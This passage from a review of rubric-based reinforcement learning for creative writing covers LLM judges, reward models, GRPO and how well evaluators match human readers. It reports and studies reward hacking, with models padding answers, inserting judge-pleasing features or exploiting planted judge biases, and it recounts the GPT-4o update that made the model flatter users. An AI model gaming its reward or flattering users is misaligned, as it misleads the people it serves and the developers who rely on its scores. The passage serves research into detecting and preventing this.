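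Rubrics also vary in how finely they divide quality. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish a single overall judgement from separately scored dimensions and from lists of yes-or-no items. A coarse score makes it more likely that a whole group ties, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. If each of G outputs passes a test with probability p, the chance of such a tie is

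p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If each output independently has a 10% chance of passing, all eight outputs in a group will fail 43% of the time, and a pass-or-fail reward will not distinguish between them. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite search queries and found that a pass-or-fail reward distinguished between outputs in only 6.5% of groups. A graded reward, which combined the search results with a rubric based on experts' judgements, did so in 44%.

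### Rubrics written for each question

Gunjal and colleagues used language models to write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. For each question, the model was given a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria that a judge could check separately. It labelled each criterion essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). A pitfall describes an error, and an answer earns its weight by avoiding that error.

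They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately, and a formula combined the results into a weighted sum. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall, perhaps because a judge can consider how faults combine, while a fixed sum counts each one separately.

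In relative terms, that version beat a judge with no rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench (medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors) and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond (a multiple-choice science exam). GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from the models learning its scoring biases. This is less of a concern for the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, because that exam has an answer key.

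A further experiment, which trained on some HealthBench questions and tested on others, helps show where the gain comes from.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
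| Rating with a model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer, without a rubric, raised the score by 7.8 points. Turning that reference into a rubric added another 4.2 points. Much of the rubric's advantage over a plain rating therefore came from information in the reference answer rather than from the checklist format.

For fiction, a rubric based on one reference text could penalise the bracelet ending, just as RLVRR's keywords would. A fixed list of generic criteria avoids this, but in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments such a list did worse than rubrics written for each question.

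### A reward model that explains its choices

Developers can also train the judge. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that compares two continuations of a story, writes out its reasons and then picks one. They started with more than 4,000 pairs in which professional screenwriters had marked the better continuation without explaining why.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and wrote its reasons.
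2. Li and colleagues kept the roughly 1,400 pairs for which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, and fine-tuned a model on the reasons and verdicts.
3. They then used GRPO on the remaining pairs, along with new pairs on which several strong models agreed. The reward was +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one.

The last step gave extra weight to confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers, and less to confident correct answers.

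On 500 new pairs, the largest version agreed with expert screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reward model of the same size that returned only a number agreed 54.1% of the time, barely above chance. Li and colleagues do not report how often two screenwriters agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remained.

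The reward model compares two stories at a time, but training the writing model required a reward for each story. The training used a method from Writing-Zero, a 2025 system by Jia and colleagues. In each group of stories, a program picks one at random as the reference. Every other story earns +1 if the reward model prefers it to the reference and −1 if it doesn't. A group of eight takes 7 comparisons this way, while comparing every pair would take 28.

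Comparing each ending with only one reference makes the reward noisier. Suppose a group contains the sticker, bracelet, Peru and pierced-ears endings. If the sticker ending is the reference and beats the other three, they all get −1, and the model can't learn from these rewards that the bracelet ending is better than the Peru one. If the bracelet ending is the reference, the sticker ending gets +1 and the other two get −1. Over many groups, better stories still get higher rewards.

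The stories came from a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen with additional training on fiction. People compared them with stories from other systems on 300 new prompts.

| Comparison | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| GRPO with the number-only reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The number-only system in the table also lacked the extra weighting, so comparing against it changes two things at once. When Li and colleagues changed only the reward model, readers preferred stories from the model trained with the reason-writing judge 62.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the better judge produced better stories, but not that the written reasons caused the improvement. The training used only the judge's verdicts, so the reasons could help only by making those verdicts more accurate.

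### Testing whether a model judges better than it writes

Motwani and colleagues wanted a method that needed neither human preferences nor a stronger model. It depends on what they call the generation–verification gap. If Q is the quality of a story on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is

average Q of the story the model picks from N of its own − average Q of one story.

A positive gap means that the model can improve its output just by writing several stories and choosing among them. For two stories, Motwani and colleagues prove that the gap is the product of two numbers:

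gap = average difference in quality × (chance of picking the better story − ½).

The chance in this formula is weighted towards pairs that differ more in quality. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. The gap is zero if all the stories are equally good or the judge is guessing, and negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse story. The paper also proves that, in an idealised version of reinforcement learning, a small enough training step improves average quality whenever the gap is positive. This guarantee covers one step at a time, because training can change the stories until the judge no longer ranks them well.

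In a test for the gap, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each wrote several stories per prompt, compared every pair, and picked the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with other stories by the same model. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when the model had only two to choose from. Their win rate rose with the number of stories and was always higher for Qwen3-8B.

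The test supports the idea, but its measure of quality was GPT-5.2's judgment. It shows that a small model can predict which of its stories GPT-5.2 will judge better, and both models' judgments may differ from human readers' in the same ways.

### Adding criteria one at a time

Rubric Curriculum RL, a method from Motwani and colleagues, uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. For each prompt, the model being trained writes eight stories. The judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward on that criterion is its win rate.

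Training begins with a single criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asks. Every 100 steps, the program adds another, such as coherent plot, believable characters or natural dialogue, until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. From step 200 to step 299, for example, there are three criteria with weights of ¼, ¼ and ½. A story that wins 3 of its 7 comparisons on prompt alignment, 4 on plot and 5 on character earns

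¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 4/7 + ½ × 5/7 = 0.61.

The interval of 100 steps comes from an experiment in which Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion each. Win rates on the trained criterion kept improving, but overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell. A model trained only on plot coherence eventually gets worse in other ways as coherence improves, so the method switches criteria before the losses outweigh the gains.

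Judging one criterion at a time also makes the signal more specific. If a judge weighs 13 criteria equally in a single verdict, that verdict provides roughly 1/13², or 1/169, as much information about any one criterion as a direct comparison on it. However, judging each criterion separately takes 13 times as many judgements, or 364 per prompt when comparing 28 pairs.

### Results on short fiction

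Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 200 prompts for short stories. As a baseline, they used Gunjal and colleagues' approach with a fixed rubric and absolute scores. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories in pairs, the baseline levelled off at a win rate of 55–65% against the untrained model. Motwani and colleagues' method kept improving and reached about 75% by step 1,300. Both results are averages over five training runs.

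The baseline is a clear case of reward hacking. Its training reward rose almost to the maximum, while its win rate fluctuated without lasting improvement. Its stories repeated phrases more than the untrained model's did, and a few contained non-English tokens in the middle of English sentences. Training does not discourage such faults if the judge's score does not reflect them.

Three professionals with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the new method's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.55. On the more specific questions, they preferred the new method's stories 61.5% of the time for coherence and about 65% to 67% of the time for the others.

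These readers saw no stories from the fixed-rubric baseline, so the human evidence shows only that the method improved the model. The evidence that it beats a fixed rubric comes from LLM judges. GPT-5.2 preferred the method's stories to the baseline's 71.4% of the time.

The method differs from the baseline in two ways, and testing each combination suggests which difference matters more. The table shows win rates against the untrained model on FictionBench.

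| How the judge scores | Full rubric from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Pairwise comparisons account for most of the gain. Introducing criteria gradually added 4.3 points with comparisons but did not help with absolute scores. Each test run covers only 40 pairs of stories, which GPT-5.2 judges seven times, so a difference of 4.3 points could easily be due to chance. On Creative Writing V3, another benchmark, the two pairwise versions had almost the same win rate against the untrained model (68.2% and 69.3%), but the full method had a much higher Elo rating (1,577 against 1,195).

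The order of the criteria does not seem to matter. Motwani and colleagues arranged them from basic skills to originality, but three random orders did as well or better, with win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. In another run, they added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the win rate dropped to 50.5%. The penalty apparently prevented the improvement along with any exploitation.

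On HealthBench, adding criteria gradually mattered more. The fixed rubric improved the score by 8.3%, gradual criteria with absolute scores by 13.4%, and the full method by 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists side effects, fairly reliably without a comparison. Whether a story has a clear plot is harder to judge on an absolute scale. The full method also slightly outperformed rubrics written for each question (13.5%), although it used the same 13 general criteria throughout. Generic rubrics may therefore have done badly in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments because of how they were used in training.

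The result for the stories still depends on how they are judged. On Creative Writing V3, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the new method's stories to the untrained model's in 59.2% of comparisons, but when it scored stories one at a time against a rubric, the average fell from 40.8 to 40.0.

### Errors in the judge and gaps in the rubric

A win rate has one built-in protection, since a group's average is always one half and cannot drift upwards as the model learns to please the judge. But comparisons still reward a trick until every story in the group uses it. To find out how models discover such tricks, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge. Their reward was

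ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards biased toward one of four features: certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. They used each bias on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical advice. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, beginning between step 68 and step 478.

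The model began exploiting a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction dataset, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones, and the model began exploiting them at step 116. Self-praise was more common in failed answers, and the model didn't begin exploiting it until step 478. This suggests that a writing judge's most dangerous biases may be towards features that often accompany good writing, such as vivid detail, because ordinary training would encourage those features anyway.

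The exploitation also harmed abilities that the training did not target. The model scored 4.5 on WritingBench before training. Its score fell to 4.4 after training on instructions with the ordinary judge, and to between 3.9 and 4.0 after training with a planted bias. Because a bonus of 0.5 is large, the experiment shows how exploitation develops but does not measure how often it happens with real judges.

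Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied errors that had not been planted deliberately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The table shows how many of these judgments all three models rejected.

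| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points that were only implied, or accepted content that was only roughly on topic. In Ana's story, a judge might mark "she finds an alternative that fits her dislike of piercing" as met because the ending mentions both her dislike and some new earrings.

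A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. The three leading models compared answers to medical questions from a model trained with that judge and from the untrained model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

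The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% was on criteria that reward it for avoiding an error or fault. A model can meet more criteria of the first kind by adding material. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a model satisfies a rubric's wording but violates its intended meaning, and gives padding as one example.

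Creative writing rubrics have the same weakness. A model trained on a rubric that rewards sensory detail, emotion and tension could learn to put all three into every paragraph, and no rubric can cover every way to spoil a story. Mahmoud and colleagues tested only medicine and science, with language models as the final judges, so the size of the effect on fiction is unknown.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

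*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, always leaving at least three, and scores every answer to the same prompt on those that remain. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns no reward whenever that criterion is missing, while an answer that is better in many ways keeps its advantage.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical test score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%, while its score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The table gives Claude's scores, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

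| Test | Best score, no dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, about half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On both tests, using the checkpoint from the model's best step would have worked better than training to the end with dropout. A developer would need a second judge good enough to identify that step, and could use the same judge to decide when to stop training.

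Some rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria cover nearly the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested removing similar criteria as a group, which improved Claude's scores further. When Motwani and colleagues added dropout to their fixed-rubric baseline for fiction, the baseline's win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on FictionBench but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on Creative Writing V3.

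Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a way to decide when to stop training without using a second judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is absent. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models gave their highest scores. The training judge's score did not show when to stop, since it was still at or near its maximum at the end.

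A different formula can stop minor virtues from making up for a serious fault. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion. If respecting Ana's dislike were an essential criterion, the pierced-ears ending would score 0 instead of 0.50. They also use a fixed check wherever a criterion allows, in which a model extracts a value from the answer without seeing the correct one and a program compares the two. On questions about images, training this way raised the average across 15 tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training that checked only the final answer. Few criteria for a story would allow such a check, but the rule about essential criteria would be easy to apply.

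Most of these remedies act during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, and could be combined with them.

### What developers report using

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a pairwise reward model for tasks without a fixed check. It reasons about a response and a fixed reference response, then gives a confidence score s that the new response is better. The system converts this into a win rate, in the usual form

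reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A score s of 1.0 would earn a reward of 0.73. The system penalises long responses by lowering s, so a penalty of 0.4 would reduce that reward to 0.65. Responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language receive no reward. StepFun also trained a second model to detect when the reward model reaches the right verdict through faulty reasoning.

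To grade research reports, StepFun has a judge mark each rubric criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle mark often didn't match experts' preferences, so the system converts the three marks into two. This leaves GRPO with less detail for distinguishing between outputs, but StepFun trusts the resulting labels more.

Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a model that judges its own responses. It compares them in pairs using rubrics for qualities such as clarity. Other rules prohibit opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good, because both are easy ways to get a higher rating. Moonshot also keeps training the judge on tasks with verifiable rewards, so that its standards don't depend entirely on its own judgments.

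In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and it began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Small-scale trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Human approval can therefore be as exploitable as a language model's approval, because people also reward some things that do not serve them well.

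These reports are valuable evidence of what companies use at scale, but they seldom isolate the effect of any one part. A company usually changes the data, the rewards and the training method together, and has little reason to pay for a second full training run to measure one of them. OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so even its explanation is a judgement about the likely cause. StepFun did test its check for faulty reasoning separately, and reports gains of 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark after 200 training steps on an internal model. That experiment compares two versions of the pairwise reward model, so it doesn't show how much worse the model would have done with a simpler reward.

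## Tests of judges and reward models against human readers

Training with a judge helps readers only as far as the judge prefers the stories they prefer. Researchers test this by having people compare or rate a set of texts, running an automatic evaluator on the same texts, and counting how often the two agree. On the two main story benchmarks, the best evaluators match the human label about three-quarters of the time. They are less reliable when the texts are close in quality, and many rank fluent model prose above expert writing.

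### Why perfect agreement is out of reach

Suppose 60% of readers prefer Ana's sticker ending and 40% prefer the bracelet ending. A judge that always picks the sticker ending will agree with a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. Two randomly chosen readers will agree with each other only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with individual readers more often than they agree with one another, without being any better at judging stories.

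The ceiling on accuracy also depends on how many readers vote on each label. The majority of three randomly chosen readers would favour the stickers 65% of the time, and the majority of 25 readers about 85% of the time. An accuracy of 65% would therefore be the highest possible with three readers per label, but about 20 points below the ceiling with 25.

Over a whole benchmark, the ceiling is the average share of readers who chose the more popular answer in each pair. If readers split 60:40 on half the pairs and 90:10 on the rest, no judge could agree with individual readers more than 75% of the time. Neither of the two story benchmarks reports this ceiling, so it is easier to compare their scores with each other than to tell how close either is to the best possible score.

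### Labels from Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. A story can collect more votes just by being online longer, so Fein and colleagues paired two stories only if the more popular one had appeared later. Both stories needed at least ten votes, and their totals had to differ by at least 25%. The more popular story was longer in 65% of the resulting pairs, so they removed pairs until the more popular story was equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. This left 43,827 pairs of human-written stories for training and 2,480 for testing.

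These filters mattered more than the amount of data. Reward models trained on 395,000 and 1.03 million less carefully chosen pairs levelled off at 65% and 70% on the test, below the models trained on the filtered set. The one that reached 70% mostly picked the longer story.

| Evaluator | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as a judge | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge | 70% |
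| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted as a judge | 73% |
| Trained on the pairs, writes reasons first | 72% |
| Trained on the pairs, names the winner directly | 78% |
| Trained on the pairs, gives each story a number | 78% |

The last model in the table learns by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is a story's score and σ is the function StepFun uses to convert a confidence score into a win rate. This 8-billion-parameter reward model beat much larger general models, all of which are now out of date.

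Writing out reasons lowered the accuracy of Fein and colleagues' model by about six points, whereas it seemed to help in *Rewarding Creativity*. Differences in training may explain this. Fein and colleagues trained their model to imitate reasons written by GPT-4.1, but did not add reinforcement learning on verdicts afterward, as was done in *Rewarding Creativity*.

Votes are an imperfect record of quality. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people also vote for social reasons and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. When they read 50 of the pairs, they found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke.

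They also tested whether the results carry over to stories written by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories each for 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Between 10 and 13 crowdworkers judged each pair. They chose the story the reward model had picked as best 57% of the time and the other story 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

The 57% is far below 78%, although a best and a worst story should be easy to tell apart. Part of the drop comes from how the results are counted, since a Reddit total pools many readers and the 57% counts individual choices. The reward model had also learned from stories written by people, and two stories by GPT-4o may differ from each other in other ways.

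### Labels from models, checked by people

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *STORYALIGN*, built a harder test in which the evaluator must find the best of four stories. Guessing would give 25%. The 1,133 items come from two sources:

- **624 items with four model-written stories.** Four other language models scored the stories. Where their rankings largely agreed (394 items), people only checked the combined ranking, and it stood if they couldn't decide. For the other 230 items, people ranked the stories themselves.
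- **509 items with one human-written story and three by models.** Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators to confirm it. They dropped 91 further items on which the annotators were unsure.

Both procedures favour a particular answer. The first partly measures agreement with other language models, and the second asks people a leading question.

| Evaluator | Correct choices |
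|---|---|
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B, a general reward model | 14.9% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the best general reward model tested | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted as a judge | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on story preferences | 75.0% |

Several general reward models did worse than guessing, which requires a consistent preference for the wrong stories. An evaluator that never picked a human-written story and guessed on the items without one would score about 14%. Existing evaluators did much worse on the items with a human-written story. One common method of scoring stories with a language model was right on 94% of the items without a human-written story and 54% of those with one. The 94% is probably too high, because language models helped to produce the labels for those items.

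Training on stories raised Qwen3-8B's score by more than 20 points, but the gain depended on the choice of training pairs. At first, Xia and colleagues presented human stories as good and model stories as bad. The resulting reward model scored below 30%, probably because it learned to recognise each source's style and ignored the story's quality. They replaced these pairs with ones that are harder to tell apart by style. In some, a model had deliberately damaged a human story, for example by changing its ending. In others, two models continued the same story, but only one was shown how the human author had continued it. The final set has about 100,000 pairs.

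### Answers that people rate about equally

In both story benchmarks, one text is supposed to be clearly better. Valid answers to an open-ended request are often about equally good, and *Artificial Hivemind* tests that case. For 50 everyday requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. People also compared answers in pairs, which gave another 12,500 judgements. The study compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models and four LLM judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the answers.

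All three kinds of score matched human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them. The study concludes that current evaluators handle such answers poorly because, in most of their training examples, one answer is clearly better.

Part of the drop occurs, however, because correlation falls when answers vary less in quality, even if the judge's errors stay the same size. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and both quality and error have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 1/√2 = 0.71. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.5/√1.25 = 0.45. The same effect applies to answers that divide raters, because their average ratings tend to be near the middle of the scale. The drop therefore doesn't show that evaluators are especially bad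 at judging close cases.

A judge's errors matter for training because GRPO compares one model's outputs for the same prompt, which are often close in quality. The errors then determine much of the ranking, and when the KL penalty is weak, even a small error can nearly eliminate a valid answer from the model's outputs.

### Readers who want different things

Readers may disagree in systematic ways. Some studies find that people prefer AI-written stories to human-written ones, and others find the reverse. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) used data from five earlier studies, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, to try to explain the conflict. The table shows four of these five studies.

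| Readers | Human stories written by | How often readers favoured AI |
|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 23.0% |
| 6 critics | Patricio Pron, a Spanish-language novelist | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, readability and how much the mood varies. For each reader, they trained a small classifier to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher. They then sorted the readers into two groups based only on which features their classifiers relied on.

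The first group consisted mostly of lay readers, whose preferences depended on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. Most critics and professional writers were in the second, which gave more weight to variety of theme, rhythm and feeling. The literature students were divided between the two.

This account is plausible, but we can't tell from the data whether the results reflect the readers or the stories they read. The critics compared AI writing with that of a prize-level writer, while the business students compared a small model's film synopses with those of ordinary writers. Each reader also took part in only one study. A classifier can use only features that vary among the stories it has seen, so readers of the same stories would look somewhat alike whatever their taste. A firmer test would give the same stories to both kinds of reader.

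If Marco and colleagues are right, a single score for quality loses useful information. Suppose that 60% of Ana's readers are lay readers and the rest are experts, and that 80% of the lay readers but only 30% of the experts prefer the sticker ending. Overall, 60% prefer the stickers, as before. But a judge with access to each reader's group could pick the stickers for lay readers and the bracelet for experts, and so agree with 76% of readers. A developer who trains on pooled preferences loses that improvement and, in this example, gives the experts the ending that most of them like less.

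### Expert writing and fluent writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent models recognise expert prose. They removed one section from a well-written scientific paper, such as the introduction or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A judge then saw the rest of the paper and compared the original section with the replacement, in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 took turns as writer and judge.

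The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. The results were worse with rubrics. When GPT-5.6 designed the instructions for writing each section's rubric, the model's version scored higher every time.

The rubrics were checklists of the paper's content. A model could satisfy them by summarizing the whole paper in every section, while human authors lost points for details they had deliberately left out.

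The remedy, which Li, Jin and colleagues call expert-aligned rubrics, takes published writing as the standard:

1. Collect passages by expert writers, and have a model write a competing version of each.
2. Generate a rubric for each passage and score both versions with it.
3. Show another model the cases in which the expert lost, and have it revise the instructions for writing rubrics.
4. Repeat, and keep the instructions that put the experts furthest ahead.

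On papers not used in the revisions, the experts went from 4.2 points behind to 2.8 points ahead on a 10-point scale. The revised rubrics give higher scores to sections that keep to their purpose and leave things out.

The fiction passages came from lesser-read novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners. The model read about 2,500 words and wrote the next 300. The original rubrics already scored the author's and the model's versions about equally, with the author 0.16 points ahead, and revising the rubrics widened the lead to 2.8. The evidence for a strong tendency to undervalue experts therefore comes from academic prose, and the size of that tendency in fiction is less certain.

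Li, Jin and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on the revised rubrics. On a scale where the human author scores 10, its story continuations rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 6.8. In blind comparisons, the researchers themselves preferred the trained model's story continuations to the untrained model's in 19 of 20 pairs, and its paper sections in 16 of 18.

The method assumes that the expert's version is better. No human readers compared the expert passages with the models' versions, so the judges' preference for the models is an error only if that assumption holds. The assumption is safe for prize-winning novelists but weaker for the scientific papers, because a language model selected those as well written. The revised rubrics have some support, since well-written papers beat GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points and badly written ones by only 0.37, but a language model assigned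 these quality labels too.

A good rubric also needs a capable judge. With the revised story rubrics, three stronger models scored the novelists above the competing model, but Qwen3.5-27B scored them 0.55 points below it.

Newer models can also fall short of expert standards while doing well on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Such gaps arise partly because benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The Epoch tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects, test models as workers, not as judges.

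### Ranking drafts by the same model

A judge that undervalues human writers may still be good enough for training, because reinforcement learning only uses it to rank drafts by the same model. If the judge added two points to everything a model wrote, GRPO would remove them when it subtracts the average score of the group of drafts.

Some evidence supports this reply. Xia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked all 16. When a reward model trained on stories and another reward model picked different stories, people usually ranked the story-trained model's pick higher. They ranked it lower in fewer than 30% of all comparisons. Motwani and colleagues provide more direct evidence from training. Their judge was only a frozen copy of the small model being trained, yet professional writers preferred the stories the model wrote after training.

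But a judge's bias towards model-written text usually comes from favouring features such as fluency or complete coverage. Some drafts have more of these than others, so the bias seldom raises all their scores equally. A judge that ranks an introduction written like a miniature paper above an expert's introduction will probably also rank the draft most like a miniature paper above more focused ones. Training on these rankings would then push the model's writing further from the expert's.

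A judge can also agree with human readers overall but fail on the one criterion that matters, as Selene did when rating logic on TimeTravel. Developers should therefore test a judge on several drafts by the model they plan to train, one criterion at a time. Accuracy on pairs of one human-written and one model-written text is a poor substitute for this test.

### Texts written to please the judge

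Even that test covers only the drafts the model writes before training. A judge can agree with readers because it rewards a feature that usually accompanies good writing. If the stories Reddit users prefer tend to have a twist, a reward model that gives twists high scores will do well on LitBench. A writing model trained on those scores could learn to end every story with a twist, and the agreement measured on the old stories would no longer apply.

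The story-trained reward model from Xia and colleagues picks stories with more very short or very long sentences than the stories marked as correct have. Uneven sentence length is typical of human writing, so the reward model may treat it as a sign of quality. A model trained with it could then learn to vary its sentence lengths without writing better stories.

Li, Jin and colleagues observed such a shift during training. They wrote three successive sets of rubrics for sections of papers, each aimed at the faults remaining in the latest version of the model. GPT-5.6 scored every version with all three sets, again on a scale that put human authors at 10.

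| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first rubrics | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round, the model outscored human authors on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score fell by 3.4 points on the second set of rubrics and did not improve on the third, which was never used as a reward. The first rubrics had ranked experts above models on unseen papers, so they would have passed an ordinary test of agreement. The second round fixed these problems but required new rubrics for the new faults.

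Training changed the story model's style in ways that its judge's score did not reflect. The trained model's sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 for the novelists and 13 for the untrained model, and it wrote half as many paragraphs as the novelists. In another run, Li, Jin and colleagues multiplied the judge's score by a second score, calculated by a short program, that measured how close 12 such features were to those of the human text. Average sentence length fell to 20 words while the judge's rubric score stayed at 8.2, so detecting the difference in style required a separate measurement.

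## Sampling studies of how varied the outputs are

A judge scores one ending at a time, so even a perfect judge would not notice that a model writes nearly the same ending every time. Sampling studies look for such repetition by collecting many answers to one prompt and measuring how much they differ. They show that language models repeat themselves a lot. It is harder to tell how much of the repetition is a fault, since people repeat each other too, and a model's answers also become less varied when it stops making mistakes.

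### Counting different answers

Suppose a model writes 50 endings for Ana's story, and a reader groups them by what happens. Forty have stickers, five have a bracelet and five have a hair ribbon. A simple count gives three groups, but it would also give three if the groups were the same size. The effective number takes the sizes into account. It is the exponential of the entropy:

effective number = exp(−Σ p log p),

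where p is each group's share of the answers. For shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is 0.64 and the effective number is about 1.9. The model is therefore slightly less varied than one that chooses evenly between two endings. Three equally common endings would give exactly 3.

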